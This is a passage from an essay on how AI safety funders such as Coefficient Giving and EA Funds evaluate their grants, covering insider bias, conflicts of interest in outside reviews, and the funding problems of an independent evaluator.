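A funder's staff are better than an outsider at judging a single programme, and also at comparing two, because their bias affects both programmes and cancels in the comparison. The outsider is better at judging whether the whole portfolio is worthwhile, because random errors average out across programmes but a shared bias doesn't. A funder can therefore reasonably use its own studies to decide which programmes to renew, but donors should be more cautious when it uses them to defend its overall record.

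True outsiders are hard to find in such a small field. Staff at two other effective-giving organisations reviewed the draft of Townsend's report. AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment, but both directors of the firm it hired had attended the camp. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a similar problem with the LTFF's last $2.8 million, most of which was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had started. Lightcone waived its 5% in fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that fees were the smaller issue, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

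Publishing the MATS studies would be the quickest improvement. Coefficient Giving could remove details about individual fellows and mentors and still report how it chose its comparison group, how many people it followed up and what it found. It would also need to publish studies of programmes it judged less favourably, since readers would learn little from favourable reviews alone. Grantees may be less frank if they expect other funders to read what they say, but an agreement before each study about what will become public would reduce that problem.

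A "GiveWell for AI safety" would take longer to build. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) says that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, is the only impact-focused charity evaluator covering AI risks, although several grantmakers work in the area. Participants in a 2025 conference session on the idea spent an hour discussing what to measure, including which citations to count and how to weigh them against press coverage. A new evaluator could check whether grantees did the work, calculate full costs and compare funded applicants with rejected ones, but it couldn't determine how much a paper reduces the risk of catastrophe.

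An outside evaluator's hardest problem might be its own funding. Coefficient Giving supplies over half of the money in AI safety, and Moore describes it as the largest single funder of charities that support other charities' work. It would therefore be both the most important funder to evaluate and the evaluator's most likely sponsor. Several donors could reduce the pressure on the evaluator by committing five years of funding in advance, and by letting it choose grants to review at random and publish its findings without their approval.
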